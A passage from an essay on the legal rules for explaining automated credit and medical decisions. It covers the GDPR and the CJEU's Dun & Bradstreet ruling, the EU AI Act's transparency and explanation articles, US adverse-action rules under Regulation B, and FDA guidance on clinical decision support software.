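Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly so that people could contest decisions. The best defense of this proposal is that an applicant may have documents as well as intuitions. Suppose a refusal letter states that the bank would have approved her if her debt had been low. If her debt is in fact low, the letter and a bank statement together prove that the file is wrong and that the error changed the outcome, so she doesn't need to ask what the bank would have decided with the correct figure.

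This works only if the letter names the field that is wrong. A program that looks for the smallest change might mention income instead, which is another reason to give several counterfactuals. If the letter says that £5,000 of debt would have been acceptable and she owes £3,000, she would expect approval, but the German tree shows that models don't always follow this pattern, so the bank should run the model again with her real figure. A counterfactual about the bank's model also can't reveal that other models would give a different decision, or take account of a job contract that the model has no field for.

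### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The GDPR allows some fully automated decisions, for example when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, Article 22 gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to state her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 gives her access to her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

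The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores the company had calculated under the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

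The CJEU held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Vienna court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A separate part of Article 15 gives her the right to check the data themselves. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria can't have a general rule that excludes such information.

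A counterfactual explanation therefore has the best legal support of any local explanation. It remains unclear whether a single counterfactual is enough, because the CJEU left that to the national court and referred to the extent of the variation. A SHAP list shows which data counted, but no ruling settles whether it describes the principles applied. An unfaithful explanation of any kind should fail, given the words "actually applied". A confidence score would not be enough. A short scoring sheet with the applicant's answers filled in would probably satisfy the CJEU, but 56 graphs or an equation with 42 features would not without a summary.

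These rights apply only to automated decisions. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that under a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less clear how independent a loan officer must be for a decision to fall outside the rule.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is strongest for access to the file, which the CJEU confirmed. The right to state a point of view is a good basis for raising neglected facts, though a right to submit a job contract doesn't oblige the bank to change its decision. Their case for what-if access and for disclosing disagreement among models is more speculative. They concede that queries could expose a company's secrets and that training many models costs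 money.

### The AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that cover their tested accuracy. Neither this article nor Article 14, on human oversight, prescribes a method. A local explanation could help a reviewer interpret one output, and tested confidence scores could support the accuracy figures, but neither alone would satisfy both articles. A readable model isn't compulsory, and a developer who chose one would still have to test it.

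Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. A SHAP list or a readable formula would explain the score, but the bank would also have to explain how the officer used it, which a confidence score couldn't do.

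The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in *Article 113*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly, and gives those meant for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. On a plain reading, a refused applicant may have a right to an explanation from August 2026, but one that covers few systems before December 2027.

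Regulators need different information than applicants do, because discrimination often becomes visible only across many cases, as it did when Amsterdam counted its model's mistakes by group. Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights go through the bodies that supervise the market to obtain the documentation the Act requires. This documentation could include test results for different groups, which neither a local explanation nor a single applicant's score would contain.

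### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply state that the applicant failed to reach the required score, so a confidence score would not be enough. The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually used. It doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the result.

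The official commentary on Regulation B lets creditors that use scoring systems explain a denial by listing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. SHAP makes a similar comparison, so a feature attribution fits this method better than a counterfactual does. A readable points system fits best, because its points are the actual contributions to the score.

With a black box, different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Model B scores an applicant with high income and high debt at 0.3 and refuses her. SHAP gives −0.15 to debt and −0.05 to income. If the notice listed both, she would think her income was too low, but Model B would have approved her if her income had been lower. LIME would count her high income in her favour, so a notice based on it would not list income. The rules don't specify which method a lender should use.

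Wrong data is easier to find. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied the report, and she can get a copy and dispute any errors.

### Software that clinicians can check

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate medical decision-support software as a device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, sets out what clinicians should see.

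The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it works, which data they used to build it and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show anything relevant to the recommendation, including missing or corrupted data. Developers should provide all this information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

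A local explanation could cover part of what the FDA wants for the individual patient, but none of the information about studies. A confidence score covers less, although the tests that support it would be relevant. A readable model would show the logic, but its developer would still have to describe the data and the studies. The guidance mentions machine learning as one possible approach, so it doesn't exclude black boxes. It doesn't settle whether a post-hoc explanation counts as the basis of a recommendation when the explanation may differ from what the model computed.

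Much of the software in the experiments on reviewers could not be exempt from regulation as a medical device, whatever it displayed. Software that analyses medical images or a signal such as an EEG is always a device, and the systems for melanoma and chest x-rays analyse images. Software that adds up the 2HELPS2B points might be exempt if a neurologist reads the EEG and enters the findings, much as the FDA accepts a heart recording that a clinician has already interpreted. But the FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because clinicians lack the time to check its output and tend to follow it. Monitoring a critically ill patient for seizures may well count as urgent. Software that fails any of the conditions can still reach patients, but the FDA may require its developer to show that it is safe and effective.
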